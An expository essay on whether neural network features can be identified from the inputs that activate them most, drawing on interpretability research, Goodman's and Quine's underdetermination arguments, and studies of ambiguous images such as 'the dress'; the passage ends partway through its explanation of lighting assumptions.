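# Whether neural network features can be identified by the inputs that activate them

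## How a feature is read from the inputs that activate it most

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. It passes numbers through a series of layers. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the rules the layers follow by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are mostly right. People who want to know what the numbers passed between layers represent have to work it out afterwards.

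To work out what a part of a network represents, researchers often find the images or texts that activate it most strongly and name what they have in common. If the ten strongest images all show dogs, researchers infer that the part detects dogs. They first used this method on image classifiers and now use it on large language models too. It is less clear how far these images settle what the part represents, because they also all show fur, and quite possibly grass in the background.

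The practice of reading a feature from the inputs that activate it most comes from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single brain cells in anaesthetised cats and, for some cells, found the most effective pattern of light only by trying one shape after another (*Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, 1962). Erhan, Bengio and colleagues applied this search to artificial networks, where a computer can run it (*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, 2009). Zeiler and Fergus took a sample of feature maps from a large image classifier and showed the nine images that activated each one most (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explained how to generate a legible new image for each part of a network (*Feature Visualization*, 2017).

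### Units, directions and features

A *unit* is a single neuron of the network. It receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which measures how strongly it responds to that input. Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024) gives a toy example in which a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Its activation is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67. Two other units in the same layer have different weights, and their activations are 1.57 and 0. A unit's weights stay the same from one input to the next but its activation changes, so the activation can carry information about the input.

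Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small set of weights to each patch of the image, producing one activation per patch. Researchers call the resulting map of activations a channel and usually treat it as one unit.

The three activations in the toy case, (0.67, 1.57, 0), make up the layer's state on that input, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of units. Its activation is the projection of the state onto it, which is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by its weight. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has an activation of 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.57, or about 1.66. The direction (1, 0, 0) has the same activation as the first unit, 0.67, so a single unit is also a direction, along one axis. A *feature* is a unit or direction proposed as a candidate for something the network represents, such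 as a dog, a German sentence or a line of Python.

Many units do not respond to just one recognisable thing, which is why researchers also need other directions. Olah and colleagues show a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. The definition in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) requires the kinds of input to be unrelated, so it excludes a unit that responds to many sorts of ball. Applying this definition takes human judgement, since somebody has to decide that foxes and cars are unrelated.

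The leading explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents far more features than its layers have dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states it as $m \gg d$, for $m$ features and $d$ dimensions. Suppose a layer has two units, which may take negative values, and has to represent three features (dates, city names and program code). Training can space the features evenly around a circle, with directions (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). A text with a date then puts the layer in the state (0.87, 0.5), and a text with a city name puts it in (−0.87, 0.5). The second unit is 0.5 in both cases, so the inputs that activate it most are a mix of dates and cities. The date direction separates them, because the projection onto it is 1 for the date and −0.5 for the city. But a text with both a date and a city gives the state (0, 1),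 and the projection onto the date direction is then only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input.

Real networks seem to mix units that each represent one feature with polysemantic units, which respond to several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks in which both kinds formed. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a network may give its most important or frequent features their own units and have the rest share units. Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic units. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce them even when the network has more units than features.

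Directions are harder to come by than units. The design of a network supplies a list of units, but any layer with more than one of them has infinitely many directions, and something has to propose the ones worth looking at. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's state as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$h(x) \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

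In this formula, $h(x)$ is the layer's state on input $x$, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which is zero for nearly every $i$ on any given input. The middle layer of an SAE may be millions of units wide, so it could simply copy the state. Training therefore penalises using many features at once. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this pushes the SAE towards patterns that recur. In the simplest SAEs, a feature's activation is a projection of the state, plus a constant, with negative values set to zero.

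An SAE produces a proposed, and incomplete, set of features. *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, mentions an SAE with 13 million features, some of which stood for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. The language model under study could also answer questions about street intersections in the city, and the team estimated from such cases that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Many SAE features respond to one recognisable kind of input more consistently than units do. But researchers generally establish this by inspecting the inputs that activate the feature, so the case for SAE features relies on the same method of reading that it might be used to support.

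### Ranking the inputs

To read a feature, researchers first choose an *input pool*, the collection of images or texts to search. Zeiler and Fergus used the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used a million images from ImageNet for a related method, and warns that the method can show only activations that occur in the sample. For example, a feature for hospital scans might not activate on any image in a pool of holiday photographs.

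Next the researcher runs the network on every member of the pool and records the feature's activation. One input usually yields many activations, one for each patch of an image or each token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a simple way to get a single number is to keep the highest. Anthropic did so for snippets of 128 tokens. In symbols, the feature's activation on input $x$ is

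$$a_f(x) = \max_p \; h_p(x) \cdot d_f$$

where $h_p(x)$ is the layer's state at position $p$, $d_f$ is the feature's direction with its length set to 1, and the dot stands for the projection. The strongest input in the pool $D$ is then

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in D} \; a_f(x)$$

Sorting the whole pool by $a_f(x)$ gives the runners-up, and the members at the head of the list are the feature's *top inputs*.

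Up to this point the procedure is arithmetic, so two people who run it on the same network and the same pool will get the same list. Then a person or another model looks at the first ten or so inputs and writes a *label*, a short description of what the feature responds to. For example, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a set-up in which a model that handles both images and text receives the top images and writes the explanation.

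Erhan and colleagues noted early on that it is hard to interpret the inputs that activate a unit most, because no rule fixes how many to keep or how to combine them, and perhaps only part of each input produced the activation. Zeiler and Fergus addressed the last problem by running the layers in reverse, from a chosen activation back to the pixels, to recover the structure in each image that had activated the unit. The nine image patches for one unit seem to have little in common, but their reverse projections highlight the grass behind the objects.

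### Synthesising an image

A pool contains only the images that somebody collected. Erhan and colleagues dropped that limit and searched over all possible images:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} \; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$, $\theta$ is the network's trained weights, and $\rho$ fixes the overall size of the pixel values. Without that limit, a computer could often raise the activation indefinitely by turning up the contrast. The search uses gradient ascent. The computer starts from random pixels, calculates whether brightening each one slightly would raise or lower the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats until the activation stops climbing. The weights stay fixed during this synthesis, whereas training uses the same calculus to change them.

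Erhan and colleagues searched from nine random starts for the input that most activates a given unit. In networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or on natural image patches of 12 by 12, the nine starts mostly led to about the same picture. This surprised them and suggested that one picture might be enough to characterise a unit. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer led to a single picture.

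Larger image classifiers bring another trouble. If the size limit is the only constraint, the ascent tends to end in an image of noise and fine repeating patterns, which excites the unit strongly and tells a person almost nothing. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so as to make a network err. They blame the patterns partly on layers that skip or pool neighbouring pixels, without claiming a full explanation. A legible *synthesised image* needs some further constraint, and researchers have tried three main kinds:

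- A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, or a slight blur at every step, removes the noise and also some genuine edges.
- Small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale before each step favour patterns that still excite the unit after moving a little. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels and rotated it by up to 5 degrees.
- A separate model of what real photographs look like can keep the search among plausible images. The results are the most photographic of all, and it becomes hard to tell what came from the unit and what from the other model.

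They argue that synthesis is useful because it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. If the synthesis is only lightly constrained, grass should appear in the picture only if it raises the activation. Researchers dispute how much people learn from such pictures, and a single picture can mislead even in a favourable case. One of their units yielded a picture with two eyes and downward curves, much like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several pictures for the same unit and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes, and "fur texture" became the better label. The unit was also activated by a photograph of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of the fur.

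### Two inferences

Labeling a feature this way involves two inferences that are easy to confuse. First, an *observer*, meaning any person or model that assigns a stimulus to a category, sorts the top inputs and decides what they have in common. The observer then attributes that category to the network, concluding, for example, that the feature responds to dogs or represents dogs. This second inference is about what happens inside the network, so it can be false even when the observer has sorted the pictures correctly.

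Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls a cell that had barely responded for three or four hours, then fired rapidly as he and Wiesel slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into their instrument. "A slide with a black dot" correctly described the stimulus, but the dot did not cause the response. The edge of the glass had cast a faint, straight shadow on the retina, and the cell responded to that line within a narrow range of angles. Hubel and Wiesel discovered this by manipulating the slide while they were still recording from the cell. Someone with only ten stored images would have to make or find new ones to run a similar test.

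Sorting the examples raises a problem even before anyone makes a claim about the network. Erhan and colleagues remark of synthesised pictures that "it is up to us to decide" which real examples fit them. When a method produces examples instead, people must decide what the examples have in common. Two observers who tend to sort things differently can label the same list differently, and the ranking formula gives no reason to prefer either label.

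### Three senses of "identify"

Whether a label identifies a feature also depends on what the label is for. In the least demanding sense, the label is *predictive*, meaning that someone who reads it can tell which new inputs will activate the feature. Anthropic distinguishes specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. A list of top inputs gives direct evidence only of specificity, because every input on it activated the feature. To test sensitivity, Anthropic had a language model search 160,000 snippets of text for those highly relevant to a label. A feature with a label about brain science stayed inactive on most of the relevant snippets, including one on the growth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system.

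In the *distinguishing* sense, a label identifies a feature if it fits that feature better than any other in the network. Anthropic found further features that covered some of what the brain-science feature missed, including one that tends to be active very close to the word "brain". A label such as "brain science" partly fits each of these features, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Feucht and Bau describe how the same thing could happen with capital letters. A small language model might have one feature for words in capitals. A larger model might have separate features for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet, and the label "words in capitals" would fit all three.

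In the *functional* sense, a label must state what the network uses the feature for. A label that predicts activation well may not do this, since a feature could be active on exactly the images that contain snow while nothing later in the network uses it. Evidence about use comes from changing the feature and watching the output. Feucht and Bau report a case where the label fits the use. Removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. Zeiler and Fergus found a mismatch when they covered different parts of a photograph of a car with a grey square. The strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the network's classification depended most on the wheel.

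## What a list of top inputs can determine in principle

Even if a label only has to predict a unit's activations, it has to do so for every input the network could receive, and a list of top inputs covers perhaps ten of them. Many different functions can reach their highest values on the same ten inputs and differ everywhere else, so the list alone can't show which of them the unit computes. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*: the evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses equally well.

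### Fur, grass or both

Suppose a pool contains photographs of furry animals, all standing on grass, and photographs of cars in car parks, with no animals or grass. Each photograph has two scores from 0 to 1, one for how much fur it shows and one for how much grass. One unit's activation equals the fur score, and a second unit's equals the grass score. A third unit adds the two scores, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative total with zero, so it activates only when the scores add up to more than 1, which requires both fur and grass.

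| Photograph | In the pool? | Fur unit | Grass unit | Fur-and-grass unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | yes | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cat on a lawn | yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Sheep in a meadow | yes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Car in a car park | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog on snow | no | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty lawn | no | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

All three units have the same top inputs in the same order: dog, cat, sheep. An observer who saw only those photographs would probably label all three units "furry animals", which is correct for only one of them. The photograph of the dog on snow activates the fur unit but leaves the other two at 0, and the photograph of the empty lawn distinguishes those two. Neither photograph is in the pool, so the observer would not find them by reading further down the ranking.

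Reading further down the list does help with a different problem, which is that the top inputs can miss a unit's weaker responses. Suppose a fourth unit matches the fur unit on animals but also has an activation of 0.6 on every car. Its top three inputs are again the dog, the cat and the sheep, but the cars in the pool rank just below them, so an observer who read further would see that the unit also responds to cars.

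In general, let $T$ be the list of top inputs from a pool $D$, let $a(x)$ be the unit's activation on input $x$, and let $t$ be the lowest activation on the list. Any function $g$ with

$$g(x) = a(x) \ \text{ for } x \in T, \qquad g(x) < t \ \text{ for } x \in D \setminus T$$

produces the same list with the same activations. Recording the activation on every member of the pool would fix $g$ inside the pool and still leave it free outside. A bigger pool helps only if it contains inputs on which the candidates disagree. A million more photographs of animals on grass would leave the fur unit and the grass unit tied, whereas a different collection can change the apparent meaning of a feature altogether, as researchers found with the language model BERT.

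### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), showed that the problem affects any prediction from past cases. He fixed a time *t* and defined a new word, "grue". A thing that someone examines before *t* is grue if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Suppose every emerald examined before *t* has been green. All of those emeralds are also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses disagree about an emerald that someone digs up afterwards, which should be blue if all emeralds are grue. (No emerald has to change colour for this.)

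A label can have the same structure. "Fur in photographs from this pool, grass in all others" fits the fur unit's activations in the pool perfectly, but it predicts an activation of 0 for the dog on snow, where "fur" predicts 1.0. No sensible researcher would propose this label, but explaining why it can be ignored is harder.

One answer is that "grue" is contrived, since its definition mentions a time and "green" has no such definition. Goodman replies by inventing a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains that "green" can then be defined as grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*. To someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, "green" looks contrived. Others think the example itself is at fault. *Qualities, Universals, Kinds*, an essay that draws on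 John Dewey's philosophy, attributes the problem to ambiguities in logical theory, but grants that telling good inductions from bad ones is important. Even if that essay is right about "grue", the fur-and-grass problem remains, because neither "fur" nor "grass" has an odd definition.

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*, which means preferring words that people have often used in past predictions. This favours "green" over "grue" and rules out the label that switches from fur to grass at the edge of the pool. It doesn't help us choose between "fur" and "grass", since people have long used both words. Entrenchment also depends on how people speak, and a network might group images in a way that no language has a word for. The lack of a word would not be evidence against that grouping.

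### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asks how a linguist could translate an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Quine points out that listening alone is a poor way to check this guess. Suppose the language has separate sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The speaker volunteers only one at a time, so the linguist never hears two of them on the same occasion, even though the speaker would accept "Animal" every time he says "Rabbit". The linguist therefore has to choose situations, ask "Gavagai?" in each and note whether the speaker assents or dissents.

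A list of top inputs provides less information than a record of a linguist's "Gavagai?" questions, because nobody chose the photographs to distinguish between hypotheses. Showing the network a photograph of a dog on snow to test a hypothesis is much more like asking "Gavagai?" in front of an animal that isn't a rabbit.

Quine then supposes that the speaker assents to "Gavagai?" in just the situations where the linguist would assent to "Rabbit?". The word could still stand for a rabbit, a brief stage in a rabbit's life, an undetached part of a rabbit, all the world's rabbits taken as one scattered object, or the abstract property of being a rabbit. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and at a part of a rabbit. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but only after working out which expression means "same".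 Quine argues that a translator can always keep an odd translation of "gavagai" consistent with what the speaker accepts by adjusting the translation of "same" and related expressions. A linguist who settles on "rabbit" is assuming that the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages.

This last uncertainty is deeper than the one between fur and grass, but it often matters less for labels. A single photograph can separate "fur" from "grass", but every photograph of a rabbit also shows parts of one, so the labels "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" predict the same activations on every image. A merely predictive label can therefore use either. The difference could matter to a functional label, for example if later layers used the feature to count rabbits. A researcher would then have to interpret those layers too, much as the linguist has to translate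 "same" first.

### Whether some groupings are more natural

Quine (1969) replied to the puzzle about emeralds in *Natural Kinds*. He traced the preference for "green" over "grue" to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds", meaning groups of things that really belong together. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one resembles a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one both count as grue. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his argument that some standard of resemblance must be innate. After a reward for responding to a red circle, a subject will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If everything were equally similar, the subject could never form a habit.

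An innate standard of similarity might still be a bad guide to the world, but Quine argues, in a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), that natural selection presumably favoured one that led to reasonably successful expectations. The standard also changes as a person grows up, and science eventually introduces standards based on theory rather than appearance. The philosopher Khalidi writes that scientists keep revising their categories until the members share important properties that support new generalisations.

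The reply explains why two people looking at the same top images would both ignore a label that switches from fur to grass at the edge of the pool. Whether it supports a claim about the network depends on how the network acquired its groupings. Training resembles natural selection in that it favours whatever leads to correct outputs, but its only environment is the training photographs. If every furry animal in them stands on grass and nothing else does, grass predicts the right answer as well as fur does, and success in training gives no reason to expect the grouping a person would choose. If the photographs include animals on snow, sand and carpets, relying on grass will often lead to the wrong answer, and the case for "fur" is better.

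Quine's argument can make a label more plausible when people and the network have had to handle similar cases. It is weakest when they haven't, and a researcher can't find out whether they have by studying the top ten inputs more closely. Khalidi's account is more useful in practice because it treats a category as a hypothesis that new cases can overturn. Those cases have to come from outside the list that suggested the label.

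### What a synthesised image can determine

Synthesised images seem to avoid this problem, since they don't depend on a pool of images in which fur always appears with grass. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first circulated in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked what such an image can guarantee about a unit's behaviour on other inputs.

They call a visualisation method $m$ unreliable if there are two units, $u$ and $v$, with the same visualisation but different behaviour:

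$$\exists\, u, v: \quad m(u) = m(v) \ \text{ and } \ u \not\sim v$$

Here $u \sim v$ means that the two units behave alike. (In words they put it the other way round, as changing a unit's visualisation without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. The formula is the version that matters for somebody reading a unit from its picture.)

Their theorems grant the reader of the picture more than a researcher would normally have. They assume that the search works perfectly, and that it supplies the input with the lowest activation as well as the one with the highest, together with both activations. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and so does the activation. For a unit that computes the function $f$, the reader therefore receives

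$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max})$$

A *decoder* is any rule that turns these four items into a predicted activation for every possible input. One decoder is available to everybody: always predict the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. Its error is never more than half the range. The main theorem is that, for many kinds of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every function $f$ of the given kind and every decoder $D$, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

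$$\sup_x \, \bigl| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \bigr| \ \geq\ \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the decoder's largest error over all inputs.

The proof constructs two functions that share the four items and disagree as much as possible in between. In a simple example, the input is a single number, and the activation is lowest, 0, at input 0 and highest, 1, at input 1. One function stays at 0 until input 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1. The other rises in a straight line to 1 at input 0.5, then stays there. At 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1. The decoder receives the same information about both, so it must make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5, it is wrong by 0.5 on both, and any other prediction does worse on one of them.

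Both functions are piecewise linear and never decrease, so the result holds even for a reader who knows that much in advance. Neural networks can represent any such function exactly, and the result therefore extends to them. To cover trained networks, Geirhos and colleagues construct a training set for which the function in question is the best possible solution. The reader can't even be sure whether a new input's activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum, because at 0.5 one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum.

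They also prove results for other kinds of function. In this table, "no" means that the four items don't guarantee a correct prediction, though a guess may still be right.

| What the reader knows about the function | Can the reader predict activations closely? | Can the reader tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | no | no |
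| It consists of straight pieces | no | no |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | no | no |
| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line joining two of its points) | no | no |
| It changes no faster than a known limit $L$ | no | only if $L$ is small |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | no | no |
| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | yes | yes |
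| It is constant | yes | yes |

The entry for weighted sums of several inputs is the most surprising, because these are about as simple as functions get. Another made-up pair of units shows why it holds. Let $s$ be the amount of snow in an image and $r$ the amount of fur, each between 0 and 1:

$$P = 0.1 + 0.9r - 0.1s \qquad\qquad Q = 0.9 + 0.1r - 0.9s$$

Both units have their maximum, 1, on fur without snow and their minimum, 0, on snow without fur. A reader who sees only these two images and their values can't tell $P$ from $Q$. But $P$ depends mostly on the presence of fur and $Q$ on the absence of snow, so on a furry animal in snow $P$ is 0.9 and $Q$ is 0.1.

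The problem arises when each input is limited separately, because the search then pushes every input to one end of its range and the result doesn't reveal the sizes of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that an added constraint on the search could make weighted sums recoverable. Erhan and colleagues used such a constraint in 2009 when they limited the overall size of the input. With weights of 3 and 4 and an overall size of 1, the input that activates the unit most is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same proportions as the weights. This works for units that take a weighted sum of the pixels, but deeper units compute something more complicated.

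A limit $L$ on how fast the unit's activation can change with its input helps for a related reason. The two functions in the proof climb twice as steeply as a straight line from the minimum to the maximum, so an $L$ smaller than their slope rules them out. If $L$ is only just large enough for the activation to get from the minimum to the maximum across the whole range of inputs, the straight line is the only function left.

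Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorems extend to top inputs from a pool, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and differ greatly at nearby points. But these are worst-case results. For each unit that a reader gets right from its picture, there is a possible unit with the same picture that the reader would get wrong, and nobody knows how often training produces the second kind. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, but they point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce. The theorems are compatible with the finding that people can predict some units' responses from synthesised images better than chance.

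They also looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to interpret. For each of 84 units in Inception-V1, an image classifier, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly, ran the synthesis for 512 steps and measured how sharply its direction turned from one step to the next. People found units easier to interpret when the synthesis turned less in the early steps. The rank correlation between turning and people's scores was −0.36, where −1 means exactly opposite orders and 0 means no relation. The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, the path's distance from a straight line, showed essentially no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence very preliminary, and the result on the second measure supports that caution.

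### Photographs and synthesised images inside an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues deliberately altered some networks so that the synthesised images became misleading while the responses to photographs stayed almost the same. Few researchers will ever study a network altered this way, so testing an unaltered one is more useful.

They used an ordinary Inception-V1 for this and synthesised images for units in its last layer. Each of those units stands for one class of object, so it is clear what the unit should respond to. They reasoned that if a synthesised image for the cat unit shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does.

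They chose ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each. At every layer they compared pairs of images by the rank correlation of their activations, which is high when both images activate the same units strongly and the same units weakly. They rescaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same class, the highest they could reasonably expect, and 0 was the similarity between two photographs of different classes, the baseline for unrelated images. They then compared photographs with synthesised images for the same class.

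The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a synthesised image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain the gap between synthesised images and photographs inside the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested two other collections of photographs, one newly gathered for the same classes and one made up entirely of classes the network had never trained on. Inside the network, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than synthesised images and photographs were, except in the last few layers. However, synthesised images may simply be further from the training photographs than either collection is.

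Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how networks process natural images. This is a fair warning about how a network gets from pixels to output, but it doesn't show that a label based on such an image would be wrong. If synthesis leaves out irrelevant background, as Olah and colleagues intend, the early layers should respond differently to the image than to a natural one. Geirhos and colleagues accept differences in simple features such as edges, but object that the mismatch continues into layers whose units are said to respond to parts of objects. In those layers, a good synthesised image of a cat should produce a response similar to that for a natural image of a cat. Their check covers last-layer units in one network, so it doesn't show whether images synthesised for hidden units would have the same mismatch.

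An image that passes the check can still suggest the wrong label. They give the example of a network trained on photographs in which all cows stand on grass. A unit might respond to grass alone while its synthesised image shows a realistic cow on grass, which would pass through the network much as a photograph does. Top photographs pass the check automatically but are no less ambiguous. Their advice is to use synthesised images to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and to look at real examples too.

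### What would narrow the possibilities

Recording weak and absent responses as well as strong ones rules out some candidate labels with little extra computation, because the network has usually computed those responses already. Quine similarly argues that a translator does better to compare the situations in which a speaker assents to a sentence with those in which he dissents, since many situations prompt neither and the first set therefore doesn't determine the second. For the imaginary unit that responds to animals at 0.8 or more and to cars at 0.6, the cars in the middle of the ranking would be enough to correct the label "fur".

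Inputs chosen for contrast can separate candidate properties that always occur together in the pool. The researcher changes one property and keeps the rest as constant as possible, for example by showing the same dog on snow or the same lawn without the dog. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because two properties have four combinations of present and absent, but ten have 1,024. The researcher also has to think of a property before varying it. If the feature responds to the soft light in which people tend to photograph their pets, swapping grass for snow won't reveal that.

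Knowing something about the function reduces the number of tests needed to determine it. If a unit's activation were a weighted sum of ten known properties plus a constant, eleven well-chosen inputs would be enough. A known limit on how quickly the activation can change lets each measurement also narrow the range of possible activations for nearby inputs. Suppose activations run from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance between images. If one image has an activation of 0.9, any image within a distance of 0.1 must have an activation of at least 0.7.

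Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building such constraints into networks, for instance by making their units more linear, or no longer visualising units by maximising their activation. Many networks are already piecewise linear, and within one piece, a unit's activation and gradient at a single image determine its activation everywhere else in that piece. But a large network has an enormous number of pieces, and an image of a dog on grass may well lie in a different piece from an image of the same dog on snow.

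## People who sort the same stimulus differently

When several descriptions fit a feature's top inputs, the label depends on which one occurs to the observer. If Quine is right that people have an innate sense of similarity, they should usually choose the same one. Psychologists can test this by showing everyone the same stimulus and recording how each person categorises it.

The category a person assigns to a stimulus can differ from the one someone else would assign, so a feature's label may partly reflect who wrote it. One person's answers can also change over time, so the same writer might produce a different label a week later. Answers can also vary with context, so a label could depend on what the writer saw just before, such as the top inputs of another feature.

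### Ambiguous figures

The duck-rabbit is a nineteenth-century drawing that looks like either a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right. Wiseman and Watt (2025), in *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, showed it online to 300 people and asked what they had seen first. Of these, 213 saw the duck first, 85 saw the rabbit first, and 2 saw neither. Most people can still see an ambiguous drawing the same way. In a horse-seal figure, 275 of the same 300 people saw a horse and 21 saw a seal.

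Many people can switch from seeing one animal to seeing the other, so the same person can also sort the image differently at different times. Psychologists call an image *multistable* if it can produce two or more mutually exclusive percepts, typically in the same person.

Context also affects what people see. Wiseman and Watt summarise a study by Brugger and Brugger, who showed the duck-rabbit to children and adults in Switzerland either around Easter or in October. People tended to see a rabbit around Easter and a duck in October, presumably because Easter made them think of rabbits. In another experiment, researchers rewarded some participants for spotting farm animals and others for spotting sea creatures. The first group was more likely to see a horse in the horse-seal figure, and the second a seal. The reward experiment is stronger evidence that context causes the difference, because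 the researchers controlled the reward, whereas October differs from Easter in many ways.

Personal characteristics are less reliable predictors. In a 1953 BBC survey with nearly 4,000 replies, older people were more likely to see the rabbit, but Wiseman and Watt found no relation with age.

### The dress

Artists made those figures to be ambiguous, but people can also disagree about an ordinary photograph. In February 2015, Cecilia Bleasdale photographed a dress in an English shop with her phone. The dress is blue and black, but many people who saw the photograph online were sure it was white and gold.

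In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by 'the dress' photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people to fill in the two colours in a sentence describing the dress. In *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, Wallisch (2017) asked 13,417 people, in two surveys a year apart, which colours they had seen when they first looked.

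| Colours reported | Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | Wallisch, 2015 run | Wallisch, 2016 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and gold | 30% | 59% | 56% |
| Blue and black | 57% | 27% | 31% |
| Blue and brown, or blue and gold | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| Anything else | 2% | 5% | 7% |

Both surveys found the same camps but opposite majorities. One possible reason is that Wallisch asked people to remember their first impression, and most of those whose perception later switched went from white and gold to blue and black. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 313 people in the smaller survey who had never seen the photograph gave much the same answers as everyone else. Picture size may also have contributed. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed the photograph at 36 per cent of its original size and found that larger versions produced more reports of white and gold.

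The variation is mostly between people, at least over a few days. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people three to five days later, only 3 reported a switch. Over longer periods, the same person's perception can also change. Of those who already knew the photograph, 45 per cent said its colours had changed for them at some point.

Lafer-Sousa and colleagues tested whether people see the dress's colours differently or merely name them differently. They had people match parts of the dress to colours from a full range, without using words. The matches formed three peaks, corresponding to the three main descriptions. In a fuller analysis, *#TheDress* (2017), Lafer-Sousa and Conway treated blue and brown as a transition between the other two. But in *How "The Dress" Became an Illusion Unlike Any Other*, Conway describes an experiment by Bosco Tjan and colleagues in which students' colour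 matches spread along a continuum, although the same students mostly gave one of two answers when asked to name the colours. People do see the photograph differently, but how sharply they divide may depend on whether they are asked to match the colours or name them.

The leading explanation is that people make different assumptions about the lighting. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the illumination, so the visual system has to correct for the illumination to recover the surface's colour. Suppose a patch of the dress sends 0.6 units of blue light and 0.4 of yellow to the eye. If the illumination supplies 1.2 units of blue and 0.8 of yellow, as in a bluish shadow, the surface reflects half of each and must be white or grey. If the illumination supplies 0.8 of blue and 1.2 of yellow, as an old-fashioned light bulb might, the surface reflects 75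 per cent of the blue and 33 per cent of the yellow, so it must be blue. The photograph contains conflicting clues about which correction to make.

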